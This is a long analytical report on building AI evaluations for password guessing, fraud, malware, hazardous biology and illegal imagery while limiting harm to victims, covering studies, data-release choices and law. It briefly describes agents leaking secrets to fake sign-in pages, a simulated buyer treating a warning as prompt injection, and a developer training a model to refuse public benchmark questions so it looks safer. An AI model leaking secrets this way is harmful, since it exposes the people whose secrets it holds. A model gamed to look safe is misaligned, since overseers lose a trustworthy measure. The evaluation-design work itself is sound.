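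Two details can still spoil such a test. First, reserved addresses may reveal that the situation is simulated. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the marketplace scam study, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an "example.com" payment address as a sign of this in nine conversations. Builders can avoid the problem by registering ordinary-looking addresses. Second, if the model has to guess a password, that step may be too easy when the builder had a language model invent the password. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* warns that such passwords are predictable.

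| Study | Passwords used | Result | Question the test can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Real, from leaks | Guessed 22.53% (RockYou) and 17.72% (2020 leak) | How many distinct human passwords can a trained model guess? |
| Rehman and colleagues | Invented, origin unexplained | Guessed at most 1.34% | Can a small model reproduce the rules behind invented passwords? |
| Zou and colleagues | Real | Guessed 12.54–31.63% of ordinary users' passwords | How much do personal details help an attacker? |
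| Ahmed and colleagues | Invented | Leaked in 19.9–76.7% of deceptive sign-in cases | Will an agent give secrets to a fake website? |

A company should also ask whether a password-guessing test would change any decision. Anand's team trained its model in 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. With 10 million guesses, the model found 5.66% of the RockYou passwords, against 4.65% for Hashcat, a standard cracking tool. Attackers can therefore already get most of this ability cheaply, and a new general-purpose model that only matched Anand's would add little to the danger. Using breached data to measure that would be hard to justify, even if the result were accurate.

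### Fraud tests without victims

In the marketplace study, simulated buyers who were credulous or mildly careful paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller cooperated. Guarded buyers, who wanted evidence of a real person behind the offer, paid in 21%. These rates depend on how the researcher described the buyers and how the models played them.

Some buyers also behaved in ways no human would. One model, Muse, sometimes broke character as the seller to warn the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, Muse, playing the buyer, reasoned that such a warning might be a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI model reads.

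Stolen chat logs would not solve this problem, because a log cannot react to a new message. To learn how persuasive an AI scam is, researchers need people who agree to take part. Heiding and Lermen did this with older volunteers, and AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of them, as reported in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

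Mai's team at the UK's AI Security Institute found another way to base a test on real criminal practice. The researchers studied incident databases and divided fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. They chose three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the scoring rules. For each scenario, the team wrote two versions of a sequence of 12 requests a criminal might make, one stating the criminal purpose and the other disguising it.

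The team put these requests to 14 models and used another model to grade the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6. For how usable the material was, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Models altered to remove their safeguards gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5% of their answers. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 points.

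The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful and needs no victim's records. Its main weakness is that it relies on experts' intuition about what a criminal could find with an ordinary web search. A measured baseline could come from volunteers using a search engine, but not from a breached database. The test also covers only text, so the team did not have to handle forged identity documents, which may be illegal.

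### How closely invented scams match real ones

Most direct comparisons come from research on detecting scams rather than committing them. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* introduced ConScamBench-278, a set of 110 real scam conversations, 18 AI-written ones and 150 harmless ones. Its detector correctly classified 97.8% of the whole set, and 97.7% without the AI-written scams.

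The comparison is too weak to establish that there is no gap between real and AI-written scams, even though none appeared. The detector caught all 18 AI-written scams, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be about one in six. The real scams were also so easy to detect that there was little room for a difference to appear.

The researchers also used LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real romance-fraud conversations between its author and fraudsters. Even after they cut each conversation at the point where the fraud succeeded or came to light, the median length was 469 messages. The romance scams in ConScamBench-278, most of which people had posted online, have a median of 14 messages. A test built from such short examples could not show whether a model can sustain a deception for weeks.

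LoveFraud02 also shows that researchers can obtain long, real conversations without taking victims' records. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) collected messages by talking to scammers too, but not enough to train a model. It used the real conversations mainly as patterns for synthetic ones.

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on whether public material can replace private records. They gathered 2,742 samples from Reddit, Google Images and paid contributors, and labelled each as scam, clean or uncertain. A security company then repeated their experiments on 59,991 private samples.

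Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, labelled 61.0% of the public samples correctly and 59.6% of the private ones. BERT, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had trained on some of the public samples, scored 59% on public samples and 39.3% on private ones. The public score was therefore close to the private score for the general-purpose model but greatly overstated BERT's accuracy on private data. This is encouraging for AI companies, which mostly test general-purpose models. But openly posted scams can end up in a general-purpose model's training data, which might inflate its score on them too.

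Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, argue that AI-written scams often miss the context of real ones. They collected reports from six public websites and labelled 1,126 of them with psychological techniques, such as urgency or false authority. They then gave eight models the opening of a real scam and a list of its techniques, and asked them to continue it. The continuations used exactly the listed techniques only 25% to 34% of the time. This may overstate the gap, because one extra technique counted as a failure and an AI model did the labelling.

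Openly posted data also raises ethical questions. The people who wrote these reports may not have agreed to be research subjects, and Ma and colleagues had to build their own collection software because such sites typically restrict direct access.

Other teams acknowledge not knowing how well their synthetic data matches reality. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) provides synthetic company emails, but its creators have not shown that results on them carry over to real email. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) contains 3,201 synthetic text-message scams aimed at older people, and its creators warn that it may miss the emotions of real victims.

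The conversations in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) are closer to real events. Privacy rules prevented Charm Security from sharing real customer conversations, so it generated 1,115 synthetic ones based on real fraud-investigation calls. If it ran the same detector on the original calls and published only the scores, outsiders would learn how much using synthetic conversations changes the results.

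### A ranking of substitutes

The table ranks test material from least to most intrusive for victims. Test builders should start at the top and move down only if they cannot answer their question with the material above.

| Rank | Material | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully synthetic | Planted secrets and controlled scenarios | May reflect only its creator's assumptions |
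| 2 | Synthetic, fitted to published statistics | A realistic mix of customers, accounts or scams | Keeps only the patterns that someone has measured |
| 3 | Donated, with consent | Real behaviour, including links between people and their passwords | Small samples of people who may be unusual |
| 4 | Openly posted | The words of real criminals | Favours what people choose to post, and may include victims' details |
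| 5 | Breached | Real behaviour on a large scale | Nobody consented, and another copy may expose people again |

The second option may itself depend on a breach, since password statistics often come from leaked lists. Using published totals exposes nobody further, but it will not satisfy people who object to any benefit from a theft. The order of the third and fourth options can also reverse, because a scam message that its target posted as a warning may reveal almost nothing about the target, while a volunteer's passwords can reveal a great deal.

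The case for using breached data is strongest in tests of large-scale password guessing, where an old list without usernames is usually enough. None of these fraud studies used a breached customer database, and their main weaknesses were a lack of human participants, measured baselines or long conversations.

To show that a less intrusive substitute is good enough, a company could build two versions of a test that differ only in their data. It should run both on several models, including at least one known to be good at the task. Before it starts, it should set the score at which it would add safeguards and the largest gap between versions it would accept. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a very small study would probably find none even if the versions did differ.

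In an invented example, a company would add safeguards if a model scored 20%, and would accept a gap of up to five percentage points between the model's scores on synthetic and real tasks. The model succeeds on 12% of 1,000 synthetic tasks and 14% of 1,000 real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +5 points, just within the limit. Even if the true gap were five points, the model would score about 17% on real tasks, and the company still wouldn't add safeguards. With 100 tasks of each kind, the interval would run from about −7 to +11 points, and the company could not rule out a score above 20% on real tasks.

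This experiment needs some real data, but the company running it does not need to hold any. A bank or security firm that lawfully has suitable records could run the real-data version itself and release only the scores, as Topcuoglu's partner did. One such study could support many later tests on synthetic data. The company would need to repeat it as models improve, because a substitute that works for weak models may fail for stronger ones.

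If the two versions give different results, the company should find out why before it asks for victims' records. The real conversations might be longer, for example, in which case the company could lengthen the synthetic ones and run the comparison again.

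## Whether collecting malware or hazardous biology creates new danger

A company can protect victims by replacing their records with synthetic ones. Doing the same with malware or hazardous biology offers little protection, because the people at risk are those an attacker might target next. Consent would not make a working attack tool safe to share either. The concern is whether an evaluator who gathers such material makes an attack easier.

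### Whether a collection of public facts can be dangerous

Some test builders argue that their test adds no risk because they used only public information. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SciHazard* about their benchmark of 2,400 harmful questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law. They limited themselves to knowledge already on the internet, and wrote that their work "merely aggregates existing knowledge" and introduces no novel risks. They then released the full dataset.

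Some argue that collecting malware or hazardous biology creates no new danger because an attacker can already look up every fact in the collection and so learns nothing from it. Password researchers make much the same argument when they say that studying a leaked list does no additional harm.

The opposing view is that looking up facts is only part of an attacker's work. Public information about a dangerous procedure is scattered across papers, manuals and forums, and some of it is wrong. An attacker has to work out which pieces matter, check them and put them in order. Test builders do much of this work, because a test needs relevant questions and correct answers. A finished answer key could therefore save an attacker a lot of effort even if every line in it is public.

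Li and colleagues adopt this opposing view when they score AI models. They rate the harm in a model's answer as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E, from 1 to 4, is how close the answer comes to workable instructions. N, from 1 to 4, is "net-new risk", or how hard the information would be to get without the model. A grader may give a high N even when each claim in the answer is public, if the model is the first to combine them into a workable plan.

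If a model answers a question of the highest severity with complete instructions that are common knowledge, N is 1 and the answer scores 3.1. If the model has assembled the instructions from scattered sources that nobody had combined before, N can be 4 and the answer scores 5, the maximum. Li and colleagues therefore count aggregation by an AI model as harmful, even though they treat their own aggregation as harmless.

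Li and colleagues can partly defend their work because a benchmark made of questions gives away much less than one made of answers. That defence doesn't cover the material they produced to check their scoring. Doctoral researchers studied AI models' answers to 173 of the questions, separated accurate harmful information from mistakes, wrote a plan of at least 200 words for each question, and noted what would still stop the plan from working. Li and colleagues say they are releasing the "expert-annotated results", which could mean only the scores or could include the plans. Their ethics board exempted the work under the rules for human participants, which do not cover people the plans might endanger.

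Benchmark papers also make claims that are in tension. Li and colleagues present their benchmark as the first to cover real-world misuse across 12 disciplines, but if nobody had assembled such a collection before, attackers didn't have one either.

### How much the organising is worth

The SciHazard study gives a rough idea of how much checking and organising could help an attacker. Doctoral researchers spent an average of 1.47 hours annotating each sample, so the 173 samples took at least 250 hours, before any review. Anyone who obtained the plans would save that time, and many attackers could not have done the work at all.

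Li and colleagues also tested how well automated graders catch errors. They changed critical values in AI answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would fail. A simple grader built on the AI model Qwen3.5-35B lowered its scores by only 1.6%, while the team's own system, which looks up facts, lowered its scores by 27%. A beginner would probably struggle to spot such errors too, so a checked answer is more useful to an attacker than an unchecked one from the same public sources.

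Uplift studies provide indirect evidence because they often compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Both groups can reach the same public facts, so much of the model's benefit must come from finding, explaining and organising them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews these studies and finds mixed results. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology tasks in a laboratory, though novices with access made modest gains on intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

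On this evidence, organised information helps a good deal with planning and analysis, but has helped less with laboratory work, where people also need practical skill. But the comparison with a test set is loose, because a model, unlike a list of answers, can answer follow-up questions, and today's models are stronger than those in the laboratory study.

SciHazard also reports results for "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and combine what they find. Their harm scores averaged 32% higher than those of ordinary models, mostly because they refused less often. By the paper's figures, the answers of both groups averaged about 1.8 out of 4 for net-new risk, so automatic gathering seldom produced anything hard to find. Gemini Deep Research was an exception. When it answered, its harm score averaged 3.0, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averages can also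 hide a few very dangerous answers, which matter most.

Building a test from public information can still add risk. A list of questions probably adds little, checked answers add more, and a tested sequence of steps adds the most. Test builders who say their material was already public should also say what they did to it.

### Where malware samples come from

Malware researchers seldom need to obtain samples from criminals, because other researchers have already collected them. MalwareBazaar, run by the non-profit project abuse.ch, shares newly reported samples. TheZoo, a public collection on the software-hosting site GitHub, includes source code as well as finished programs. VirusShare is a much larger archive that gives researchers accounts on request. Defenders use these collections to build and test antivirus software.

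If a sample is already in an open collection, one more copy in an evaluator's lab adds little danger. But the danger depends heavily on the sample's form. A compiled malware program, the version that runs on a computer, usually connects to servers chosen by its original owner, and antivirus software may already detect it. Someone with the source code can change the servers, add features and make a version that antivirus software doesn't detect.

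Zeus and Mirai show why the first release of source code matters so much. Zeus stole online banking details. After its source code leaked in 2011, criminals used it to build successors, including Ice IX and Citadel. Mirai's author published its source code at the end of September 2016, and other people soon ran their own versions. About three weeks after the release, a Mirai attack on the internet company Dyn made Twitter and other major sites unreachable for many users.

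Some of these attacks might have happened anyway, since criminals were already using Zeus and Mirai before the code was published. But later malware reused the code, so its release probably made some difference. Publication also let defenders study the code, though they might have been able to do that with a privately shared copy.

An evaluator who downloads Mirai today creates less danger than its first release did, because criminals already have the source code. A company would create a comparable danger only if it published code that criminals did not yet have, which it could do by accident. Suppose a test requires an AI model to write a new variant of known malware, and the model succeeds. Even if the original has been public for ten years, the variant is new, so a company that publishes the model's answers to support its score is releasing new malware. The answers may therefore need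 stricter handling than the samples used to build the test.

### How recent tests handled their samples

Three recent projects tested whether AI models can recognise or explain malware. This is a defensive skill, but anyone testing whether a model can write malware would face the same choices about storage and release. All three projects used decompilation, which converts compiled programs back into approximate, readable code.

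Efe and Raina (2026) used 50 malicious and 50 harmless programs in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*. All but one of the malicious programs were real samples from theZoo, including 13 from the Mirai family. The researchers compiled every program from source and decompiled it in an isolated container with no network connection, and they never ran the malware. They released the decompiled code, reasoning that people could already get the samples.

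For *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) combined older samples with 120 programs newly submitted to MalwareBazaar in 2025. They kept the programs in an encrypted store with restricted access, analysed them on isolated virtual machines, wiped leftover files after each experiment, and recorded access and provenance. They report scores and do not mention releasing the samples.

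Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, built a test called MalEval from 230 malicious Android apps. They paired the apps with 62 reports by expert analysts so they could compare an AI model's account of an app with a professional's. They made the code and dataset public.

| Project | Malware | What the team made public |
|---|---|---|
| Efe and Raina | 50 programs, mostly from theZoo | Decompiled code and evaluation code |
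| Chawla and Prasad | Older samples and 120 from MalwareBazaar | Scores |
| Zheng and colleagues | 230 Android apps from public collections | Dataset and evaluation code |

Malware collected to build a test might escape from the lab and infect other computers, or someone might learn from it or reuse it. Isolated machines and a rule against running the samples deal with the risk of escape, but they don't prevent people from learning from the code or reusing it once a team has published it.

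Efe and Raina's reason for publishing is fairly strong in their own case, because an attacker who wants Mirai can get its source code, which is more useful than a rough reconstruction. They also admit that some risk remains, which the SciHazard team does not. They sensibly advise others to use the material only in controlled environments, but they cannot enforce this. Their reasoning wouldn't apply to a sample that only a few security companies hold.

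Chawla and Prasad handled the programs carefully, but the permission they cite is weak. They say MalwareBazaar's licence allows free use for research. A copyright licence shows whether a collection's owner objects to copying, not whether the copying helps criminals.

Their quarantine also covered only the programs. They gave the decompiled code to commercial AI models and used code from 100 of the older malicious files to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's cloud service. The added danger was probably tiny, because decompiled text can't infect anything by itself and Google already has plenty of malware samples. But sending another company the text of an unreleased attack tool or a biology answer key would disclose dangerous information. An evaluator that promises to keep dangerous material on its own systems has to apply that promise to the questions it sends to other companies'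 models.

The aggregation argument also applies to MalEval. Zheng and colleagues kept 200 of the 4,534 samples from one of their sources, after excluding apps with unclear reports and removing duplicates. They note that apps with a matching high-quality report are scarce, so their collection adds to what was already available. A criminal might use it to find out which apps steal banking details and how analysts recognised them. But the team drew on public reports that describe these behaviours, and defenders probably gain more than criminals from having reliable descriptions in one place. Publishing the dataset seems reasonable, though the public availability of each app isn't enough to justify it.

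Recent malware, like a recent password leak, makes a test more realistic. Chawla and Prasad trained a conventional detector on the older samples, from 2017. It correctly classified 98.5% of files from the same collection, but its reported accuracy on the 2025 files was 74.3%. The paper's own counts give 88% for the 2025 files, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The harmless files in the newer set were also chosen to resemble malware, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, a test built only on well-known old samples could overstate how well a model handles current threats.

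A second weakness of old samples is that AI models may have read about them during training. Zheng and colleagues say they could not rigorously rule this out. Evaluators therefore have good reason to want recent malware, but that is the malware the fewest defenders can recognise. Testing on it in isolation and publishing only scores and counts seems the best compromise. Outsiders can still catch some mistakes from those numbers, as the mismatch in the 74.3% figure shows.

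### WMDP and SciHazard

A correct answer about a dangerous pathogen may stay useful for decades, because biology has no equivalent of the antivirus scanners that make old malware less useful. Test builders therefore have to decide more carefully what to write down about pathogens than about malware.

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and other researchers published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. The researchers filtered out sensitive information before releasing it, and its proxy questions leave out the dangerous step itself.

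Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on a technique that thousands of ordinary laboratories use. A proxy question might ask why the technique sometimes fails, without mentioning the dangerous procedure. A model that cannot answer is unlikely to be much help with that procedure. A low score on a proxy test is more informative than a high one, because a model that answers correctly may still be unable to help with the rest of the procedure.

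Current models no longer get low scores. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a programming model before its release, lists WMDP biology scores of 78% to 86% for four openly available models. Scores that high can't reassure anyone that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them.

Li and colleagues consider WMDP too shallow because it tests a model's recall of facts. SciHazard instead asks for harmful help directly and provides no answers. To write the questions on physical substances, the team took 1,548 controlled substances from official lists. AI models named three technical obstacles to misusing each substance, and the team combined these with four stages of an attack, from getting materials to using the weapon. Questions in fields such as economics and computer science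 came from documented attacks and failures. Another 600 questions use similar vocabulary for harmless purposes, to check whether a model refuses too much.

This design makes SciHazard a more direct test of whether a model will help someone who asks. But each question names an obstacle that an attacker would have to overcome, so someone who read all of them would have an organised list of the difficulties, though not the solutions. Experts checked that the obstacles were scientifically valid, which makes the list more reliable than an attacker's own guesses.

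WMDP removed material because it was sensitive, whereas SciHazard admitted material because it was public. The WMDP rule seems better for deciding what to release, because a fact can be both public and very dangerous. The SciHazard rule is easier to apply, because a researcher can check whether something is online but needs expert judgement to decide how much it would help an attacker.

Experts can make that judgement with some consistency. Three experts who rated the same answers agreed only moderately on overall harmfulness (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement rose to 0.77 when they rated net-new risk separately. Li and colleagues could have rated their own questions for net-new risk and held back any that rated high.

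### Why some tests stay private

Meta sorts its biology tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of dual-use skills (those with both helpful and harmful uses), and private tests of high-risk skills. WMDP is in the first group, and the Virology Capabilities Test, written mainly by the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is in the second.

The high-risk group includes two tests that Meta developed with outside experts. In one of them, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 full laboratory protocols for acquiring and growing them. Meta then turned the protocols into 400 multiple-choice questions, for example about which step is missing. Meta keeps the questions private even though the organisms are low-risk. It doesn't give a reason, but a possible one follows from the aggregation argument. If an organism is similar enough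 to a dangerous one to make the test valid, a checked protocol for it may also help someone working with the dangerous one.

Keeping the questions private also helps keep the results accurate, since a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested. A developer could train its model to refuse the exact questions in a public benchmark such as SciHazard, which would make the model look safer than it is.

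The drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot check it. They can't tell whether the answer key contains mistakes or whether the questions are too easy. They also can't tell whether a company chose questions that its own model would fail, which would make the model look safe enough to release.

Meta's results give a rough idea of what the private tests added. Meta compared its Code World Model with three other openly available models to see whether releasing it would increase the danger. The new model scored lowest on all five private biology tests and on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a public test, so the public and private results supported the same decision.

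The private tests revealed more about the other models. On WMDP's biology questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.3% and 40.7%, while human experts scored 22%. A company that relied on WMDP would have missed this considerable difference in practical virology. The virology test may have shown the difference because it is harder and covers troubleshooting, not because it is private. But if it were published, models could learn the answers and the difference might disappear.

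A private test is easier to trust if the company being tested doesn't control it. Several developers can use SecureBio's tests, for example, without writing the questions or the answer key. Publishing the number of questions, how experts chose them, human experts' scores and a few harmless examples would reveal little to an attacker. Doing this and having an independent reviewer read the full set would answer much of the objection to secrecy. Outsiders still couldn't find an error in a particular question, which is a real loss.

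### The Biosecurity Data Levels

A 2026 proposal would control some hazardous biological data before it reaches the public. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents a version of the proposal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels and controls in more detail.

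The proposal sorts new data by how much it might help an AI model learn dangerous skills, such as predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
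| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect their hosts | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Screening before access, inside a secure environment |

Researchers would run their programs inside the secure environments instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already study health records this way. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

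Some evidence suggests that restricting data can limit what models learn. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, and the model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity (described in Chan et al.). Leaving data out is therefore weak protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it, which is the main argument for controlling access at the source.

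It is unclear how much data the proposal would restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues say the "vast majority" of biological data would fall in BDL-0, but they give no percentage. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they want to protect only a narrow band. BDL-1 does not look very narrow, since it could cover new sequences from any virus that infects an animal or plant, although its controls are light. The rules would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall data already on the web.

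The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had earlier argued against restricting training data, on the grounds that nobody can identify in advance the data points that let a model make dangerous predictions but not useful ones. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. This objection applies less to the new proposal, which would let approved scientists keep using restricted data, but it casts doubt on whether anyone can assign the levels correctly.

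Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because they assume models need those measurements to learn dangerous skills. They concede that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, lightly protected BDL-1 data could turn out to be dangerous, and the levels would need revising.

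### The COVID-19 objection

Many early studies of how the new coronavirus enters human cells might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4, a University of Virginia scientist wrote in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Researchers shared the virus's first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were doing these studies, and the vaccine makers Moderna and BioNTech were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

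The proposal includes an exception for outbreaks. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before it understood the threat. The panel might not have met by then. A delay of a few weeks could have slowed vaccines, tests and public health measures.

This is a thought experiment, and its author supports the proposal overall. It is convincing about timing, but it doesn't show that the delay would have been long, because scientists with existing approval might have kept working under the controls. Governments could lift restrictions automatically when a new virus starts infecting people and let the panel restore them later. That would avoid the delay but release data before anyone had judged how dangerous it was, and the panel could then restrict only what scientists produced afterwards.

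### What the levels would mean for test builders

The proposal covers data for training biological AI models, so it would not directly restrict written tests such as WMDP or SciHazard. A company could adopt every level of the proposal and still publish a checked answer key on growing a dangerous virus.

It would matter much more for tests of the biological models themselves. To test whether a model can predict how a mutation changes a virus, an evaluator compares its predictions with laboratory measurements. The measurements should be new, so that the model can't have learned them in training, but BDL-3 and BDL-4 would restrict new measurements of this kind. The evaluator would need approval and would have to run the test inside a secure environment. Staff there could return only the score, much as the security company in Topcuoglu's scam study tested models on its private samples.

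Developers may be reluctant to put a valuable model on someone else's computer system. Small laboratories may not be able to afford a secure environment, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared one. Without a shared environment, the rules could leave testing to large companies, which have the greatest interest in a favourable result.

Builders of written tests could still use the proposal's method, in which scientists classify their data before they collect it and a committee then reviews the decision. Before it pays experts to write anything, a company could decide how sensitive its questions, answers and model outputs will be, and base its storage and publication rules on that decision. It should classify the three separately, because harmless questions can have dangerous answers. If the experts find that a full answer key would be too dangerous to keep, the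 company can still switch to proxy questions. Once they have written and checked the key, the company has to protect it from theft for as long as it exists.

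## When the law forbids holding the test material

Good security makes malware or a biology answer key less dangerous, but it cannot make it legal to hold contraband such as child abuse images. The law restricts much other material only in part. A company may be allowed to hold it for some purposes but not others, or to hold it but not buy it or pass it on.

An evaluator can break the law when acquiring material, while holding it, or when the model under test generates new material. The last risk is easy to overlook because a test can start from a written request and end with an illegal image.

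### Acquiring stolen data

Computer misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, punish people who access a computer without permission. Downloading a leaked file from a public website does not normally count as such access, but trying a leaked password on the account it belongs to probably does, even if the only aim is to check whether it still works. Demir and colleagues' tests of exposed API keys raise the same question of whether the access was permitted.

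Other laws cover stolen credentials. American federal law forbids trafficking in passwords, and possessing fifteen or more stolen card numbers or similar means of using an account, but only if the person intends to defraud, which an honest evaluator does not. British law makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to break into a computer. A company that publishes a test set containing working passwords therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that keeps the set private.

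Buying data adds further risks. In 2020 the US Justice Department published guidance for security firms that gather intelligence on criminal forums or buy stolen data there. The department considers prosecution unlikely when a firm buys back its own data for a legitimate purpose. If the purchase includes other people's data, the department advises the buyer to set that data aside without examining it and contact the police or the owner. Good intentions may not protect a buyer if the seller is a terrorist group or is under US sanctions.

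The guidance gives little reassurance to an evaluator who wants to use strangers' records as test material, because it tells buyers not to examine those records. It also does not grant anyone immunity.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make such systems safer. It does not cover possession of stolen records, bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

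### Holding other people's data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to personal data even after hackers have made it public. An evaluator needs a legal ground for using such data. Without the victims' consent, the evaluator would usually have to show a "legitimate interest" that their interests do not override.

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and skip notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and must use data that identifies nobody if such data would serve their purpose. This last requirement resembles the ethical condition of necessity, but it is a legal duty.

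Privately funded research can qualify, so an AI company could claim these concessions for a proper study. It would have a weaker case for a routine product check before release. The company would still need a legal ground for using the data, and stricter rules apply to data about health, sex life or criminal offences. Those rules would make the Ashley Madison records much harder to use than a list of passwords without usernames.

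British law also makes it a crime, under the Data Protection Act 2018, to knowingly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The Act allows defences for preventing crime, for acting in the public interest and for academic work intended for publication, but the accused has to prove them. A company that downloaded a stolen customer database in London would need one of these defences to be confident that it was acting lawfully, although Ienca and Vayena hold that research on hacked data is usually lawful. A bank that tests a model on its own customers' records avoids this particular problem, because it is the organisation responsible for them.

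### Generating forged identity documents

An AI company may want to know whether its image model can forge a driving licence good enough to open a bank account. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce a false identification document without lawful authority. Unlike the offences on stolen credentials, this one does not require an intent to defraud. It is debatable whether an image on a screen counts as a document, but a cautious company may not want to risk prosecution.

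Britain's Identity Documents Act 2010 makes it an offence to possess a false identity document without a reasonable excuse. A safety test might well be a reasonable excuse, but the Act does not list the excuses that count.

Evaluators can get around the problem by asking the model for documents from an invented country. This would test whether the model can produce a convincing photograph and realistic security features, but not whether a forgery could fool a bank's software, which checks for the design of a real licence. To test that, the evaluator may need permission from the agency that issues the licences. Forgers don't wait for permission, so they may learn what a model can do before its developer does.

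### Why child sexual abuse material is the hardest case

An evaluator could test whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse images by trying to make it do so, but if the model produces one, the evaluator has made an illegal image. A test that is better at finding weaknesses therefore creates more legal risk.

Evaluators also have an ethical reason to create as few child sexual abuse images as possible, even with legal permission. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that these images do harm as soon as someone creates them, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when people share it.

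Evaluators can gather some evidence of whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material without generating any of it. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a rule of thumb from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology. If a model can depict both children and nude adults, Thorn assumes it can combine the two. An evaluator can lawfully check for each ability separately.

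Removing one of the two from the training data may not prevent the combination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a test that used a harmless proxy. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The results suggest that incomplete filtering is not enough, but they do not show what complete filtering would achieve.

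Neither method shows whether the safeguards on a finished product will stop a determined user. A model may have both abilities and still refuse every illegal request, or it may refuse obvious requests and comply with disguised ones. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to imitate offenders' real behavior while staying within the law, but for this material a company often cannot do both.

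### Britain's technology testing defence

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose, and will not criminalise AI developers.

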